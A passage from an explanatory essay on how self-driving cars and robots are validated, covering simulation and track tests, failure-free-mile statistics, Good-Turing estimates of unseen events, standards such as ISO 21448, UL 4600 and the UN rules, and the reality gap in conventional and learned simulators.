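The researchers then ran seven of the tests on the real track with a dummy pedestrian. Two of these had been unsafe in simulation, and 5 of their 8 real runs were unsafe, including one collision. The other five had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 real runs were safe. In the remaining run, the car passed 1.94 metres from the dummy, although the simulator had predicted 5.85 metres.

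These results support using simulation to choose track tests. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so running all 1,294 tests there would have taken more than 200 hours. But the samples are small, and 3 of the 8 track runs that were expected to be unsafe based on simulation turned out to be safe.

Fremont and colleagues tentatively traced the collision to Apollo's failure to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another unsafe run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four unsafe runs, it kept switching between giving way and going first, and a better environment model might not have prevented that. The search covered only three quantities, so it could not have found a failure involving a pedestrian who dropped a bag and turned back.

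### What failure-free miles can show

Real driving needs no list, but it takes many miles to show that a rare event is rare enough. Suppose a car has a fixed probability *r* of causing a death in each mile, and one mile does not affect the next. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is

(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*rn*).

If a car has driven *n* miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper bound on its death rate per mile, *r*, is the rate at which it would have had only a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without one. Setting *e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

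In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, written for the research institute RAND. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it matched that rate, a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to prove their safety before release.

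At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Paddock in Polizeros' *Test driving autonomous vehicles for safety is not practical* (2016). In an announcement about its simulator, Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million driverless miles. The distance is no longer out of reach, but Waymo drove most of those miles after opening its service to the public, so RAND's conclusion about proving safety before release still stands.

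It takes fewer miles to measure the rate of a more frequent event. In a mailing-list reply titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) read from RAND's graph that about 1 million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. That is reasonable, but a car can also make a crash worse after the impact, as Cruise's did when it dragged the pedestrian.

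The calculation also assumes that *r* stays the same. Zhao and colleagues warn that software updates and changing surroundings, such as new roads and roadworks, can break this assumption. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death, the last 5 million of them with new software. If the update could have changed anything, only those 5 million miles count, and the upper bound rises from 3 deaths per 100 million miles to 60. Discarding all the old miles is usually too strict, because most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. But a company that wants to keep counting them needs evidence that the update did no harm elsewhere, and Waymo's school bus recall shows that this cannot be assumed.

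Widening the operational design domain (ODD) causes a similar problem. If only 1 million of the 100 million miles were on freeways, the bound for freeways alone is 3 deaths per million miles, 100 times the bound for the whole record. A company that then moves much of its service to freeways cannot rely on the whole-record figure.

### Estimating the share of events never seen before

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary fleets that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles it has met each kind about ten times, and with luck its engineers have fixed them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, so over the same distance it meets only 1 per cent of them. Fixing all of those would lengthen the average distance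 between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Both fleets have logged about 1,000 surprises, so the total doesn't distinguish them. The number of kinds that appear only once does. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War while working on the German Enigma cipher, as *STADS* (2018) recounts. If *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once among *n* events, the probability that the next event is of a new kind is about

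*f*₁ ÷ *n*.

If 50 of 1,000 logged events are of kinds seen only once, about 5 per cent of future events will be of kinds never seen before. This is because an event removed at random from the log has a 50 in 1,000 chance of being of a kind that appears nowhere else in it, and the next event to occur is in nearly the same position. The estimate is close to zero for Koopman's first fleet and about 99 per cent for the second.

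The estimate requires events to be independent samples from a single distribution, as *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) states. A new city, the first winter or a software update can all change that distribution. Events from a fleet are also not always independent. If seven cars enter the same closed lanes on one day, one occurrence appears in the log as seven events, and the estimate comes out too low.

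The estimated share of unseen conditions also depends on how finely people sort the events. Pal and colleagues sorted 1,533 short recordings of two people's movements into 14 kinds by activity. Adding the tilt of the sensor produced 44 kinds, and adding the intensity of movement produced 78. The share of movement that fell into rarely recorded kinds rose each time. A car company could make its unseen share look small by recording every closure as "roadworks", even if its software handles cones and barriers differently. Before using the estimate, the company would have to choose categories that match differences in what the software must do.

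The method's accuracy also depends on how rare events are distributed. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that the method works well when there are very many rare kinds of event, but can be badly wrong relative to the true value when rare kinds become rarer very quickly. Self-driving is probably the first case, so the method is probably suitable statistically. The estimate gives only the frequency of new kinds, not how dangerous they are, so Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each kind by its consequences, though the weights for kinds nobody has seen would be guesses.

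### ISO 21448, UL 4600 and the new UN rules

ISO 21448 is the road-vehicle standard on hazards caused by insufficient specification, such as having no rule for a person under the car, or insufficient performance, such as a sensor that cannot detect glass. Either can lead to harm when a triggering condition occurs, such as a glass door in the corridor.

The standard also sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains. A wet floor is an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody lists it. In the procedure that *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes, a manufacturer specifies the system and its ODD, looks for hazards and their causes, tests the known hazardous scenarios, searches for unknown ones, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the manufacturer changes the system and repeats the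 steps. After release, the manufacturer keeps looking for new problems and, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), checks whether its earlier estimate of the risk was accurate.

The manufacturer must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios "meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence", a requirement quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). The standard suggests 16 methods but does not say how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if there are very many rare triggering conditions, finding enough of them may cost more than any company can afford, even if it has fixed every known one. Koopman writes on his blog, Safe Autonomy, that finding 90 per cent of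 dangerous cases is good enough for a system that helps a driver recover from mistakes, but far from enough for a system that operates without a driver.

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers autonomous products more generally. It requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It sets no fixed series of tests and no pass mark, but it contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls for the argument to address and calls for measurements in operation that would reveal a false claim. The lists let companies learn from problems that others did not expect, although they too contain only what somebody has already thought of.

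International rules now take a similar approach. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles, which require a safety case and a safety management system (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts, a regulation for approving vehicles and a Global Technical Regulation. The second requires simulation, track tests, real-road tests and monitoring after deployment, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Neither covers driver assistance (CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*), so they would not have applied to Autopilot. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on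 Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). That caution is sensible, because flaws in a simulator weaken any safety case that relies on it.

### The same test in simulation and in reality

A simulator is an environment model, so it can omit the same conditions as the system it tests. If neither the delivery robot's software nor its simulator represents wet floors, simulated tests won't reveal whether the robot can handle them. ispace's simulations of its Moon landing had this weakness.

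A simulator can mislead testers by hiding real failures or by producing failures that would never happen. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports both problems. The study ran the same indoor tests with a small real car and a simulated copy, using two driving systems. One was modular, with separate programs for detecting obstacles, planning and steering, and used lidar. The other was a single neural network that turned camera images into steering commands. The study also tested a real car with simulated sensor data and a real car with virtual objects inserted into its real sensor data.

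| System and course | Failures in simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, obstacles near a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

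The modular system failed because of errors in detecting obstacles. When the researchers gave it the obstacles' true positions, it completed all eight runs in both the simulated and real worlds. The simulated lidar was too perfect to cause the errors that the real one did. The neural network was trained on real camera images, so the simulated images on the first course were probably unfamiliar to it. The simulated car also travelled 30 per cent too far at a given throttle setting and turned left too sharply, but this mattered less than the sensor data.

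The two rows for obstacles near a bend add up to 5 failures in 13 simulated runs and 4 in 13 real ones. The simulator was wrong about every run of the neural network and about half the runs of the modular system, but the totals alone would make it look quite accurate.

The exact rates are weak evidence about full-size cars, because the car was small, the tests took place indoors and each row has few runs. Research on full-size cars is plentiful but uneven. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies and found that 76 per cent tried to reduce the gap. Only 61 studies measured more than one aspect of it, such as sensor data, vehicle motion, driving behaviour and safety outcomes. Unless studies measure these aspects together, it is hard to know whether a more realistic image leads to a more accurate test result.

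Roboticists use simulators widely but distrust them. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020) surveyed 82 robotics developers, of whom 85 per cent used simulation for testing. The problems it identified include differences between simulation and reality, results that developers could not reproduce, and computing costs. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) notes that the same simulation can give different results on different computers. A workshop report, *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), still calls field testing the gold standard and adds that simulators are especially hard to check for places such as space and disaster areas, where few measurements exist. Schiaparelli's designers had this difficulty with its parachute.

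Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator statistically before relying on it. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The testers want 95 per cent confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but these figures give only 83 per cent confidence. After they improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9 per cent), which is close enough to the road rate to meet the 95 per cent requirement.

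This is a useful minimum check, but as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, two similar rates can come from entirely different failures, as happened on the course with the bend. The check is also weakest for the rarest events. If 500 road scenarios include no crash, a simulator that cannot produce crashes will match their crash rate exactly.

### Learned simulators

Engineers write the physics and scenery of a conventional simulator. A learned simulator, often called a world model, is a neural network trained on many recordings to generate the next camera image from the current one and the robot's action. Engineers don't have to program how a towel folds, but they can't easily inspect what the network has learned about towels.

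These simulators have become good at ranking robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's movements. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared eight policies' scores in a learned simulator with their scores on a real-world leaderboard and found a correlation of 0.989, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The comparison took 100 hours of computing on a graphics chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies and 540 evaluations. That test was easier in one respect, because the simulator received the policy's actions as a finished sequence, so the policy never reacted to a generated image.

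Success rates in a simulator can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If three policies succeed 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the time in reality and 40, 60 and 80 per cent in the simulator, the correlation is 1. Learned simulators tend to overestimate success. Both simulators tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality, and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in its simulator than on real robots. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes "hallucinated success", in which the generated video shows the robot completing a task that it would have failed in reality.

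In the neural-network simulators that *DreamTrue* (2026) used for comparison, a policy that failed every time would have received a success rate of about 9 per cent, because the network often showed failed grasps as successful. *DreamTrue*'s training method reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *DreamTrue* measured these errors against a conventional simulator, so the remaining gap with real robots is unknown.

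A simulator's optimistic bias matters little when a developer is choosing the better of two policies, but it matters a great deal when someone is deciding whether a robot is safe enough to work near people, because the failures they are looking for are the ones the simulator is most likely to miss. Even the simulator's ranking of policies may not hold for new ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge one that encounters new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated images.

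Waymo uses a learned driving simulator, the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's video-generating model Genie 3. The simulator produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a written request, move other road users, or replay a recorded drive with a different decision. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture. Because Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, Waymo says the simulator can create situations that its own fleet has never encountered.

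### Field data and the rehearsal of rare events

Developers respond to criticism about shared omissions by pointing out that they correct simulators with field data and use them to test events too rare or dangerous to stage. Both practices are valuable. Fremont and colleagues fed the timings from their track tests back into the simulator and found that the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not fully capture a slight uphill slope. Once engineers know about an omission, they can correct it and repeat all the earlier tests. After one car has met an unusual road closure, a company can simulate thousands of variations and protect the whole fleet.

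Simulation is a less convincing defence against conditions that nobody listed. An engineer still has to ask for an unusual hazard, such as an elephant, even if a program then varies its size and position. Videos also show what floodwater looks like much better than how deep it is or how well tyres grip beneath it. Waymo published a simulation of a flooded street two months before one of its cars drove into real floodwater. The company has not said whether it had tested the car's software on similar roads, so the event does not prove that the simulator was wrong, but it does show that being able to simulate a hazard does not guarantee that the car will respond to it correctly.

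Field data helps more when a company's fleet keeps meeting the same few hundred surprises, as one of Koopman's two fleets does, because each correction then prevents many later failures. In Koopman's other fleet, nearly every surprise is new, so a correction may protect against an event that never happens again. A company could apply the Good-Turing estimate to its own logs to find out which fleet it resembles, provided that it chose its categories honestly and repeated the calculation after major changes.

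In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman believes that self-driving cars face the second situation. Many of his examples are combinations of ordinary things. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then go, but if a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. A list that includes people, poles and stop signs separately could easily leave out this case. Koopman also doubts that adding training examples always corrects a learned behaviour, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for its buses.

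His argument relies partly on defining "edge case" so broadly that it covers any mistake by a car without an equipment defect, which makes a counterexample impossible. It is easier to defend his practical conclusion that companies should plan for surprises that testing has missed and that, for now, they need people who can help the car remotely. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, the remote assistant understands the scene and has enough time and control to act, and the assistant rarely makes mistakes. An unlisted condition is most likely to prevent the first of these, because a car that mistakes the condition for something familiar will not request help.
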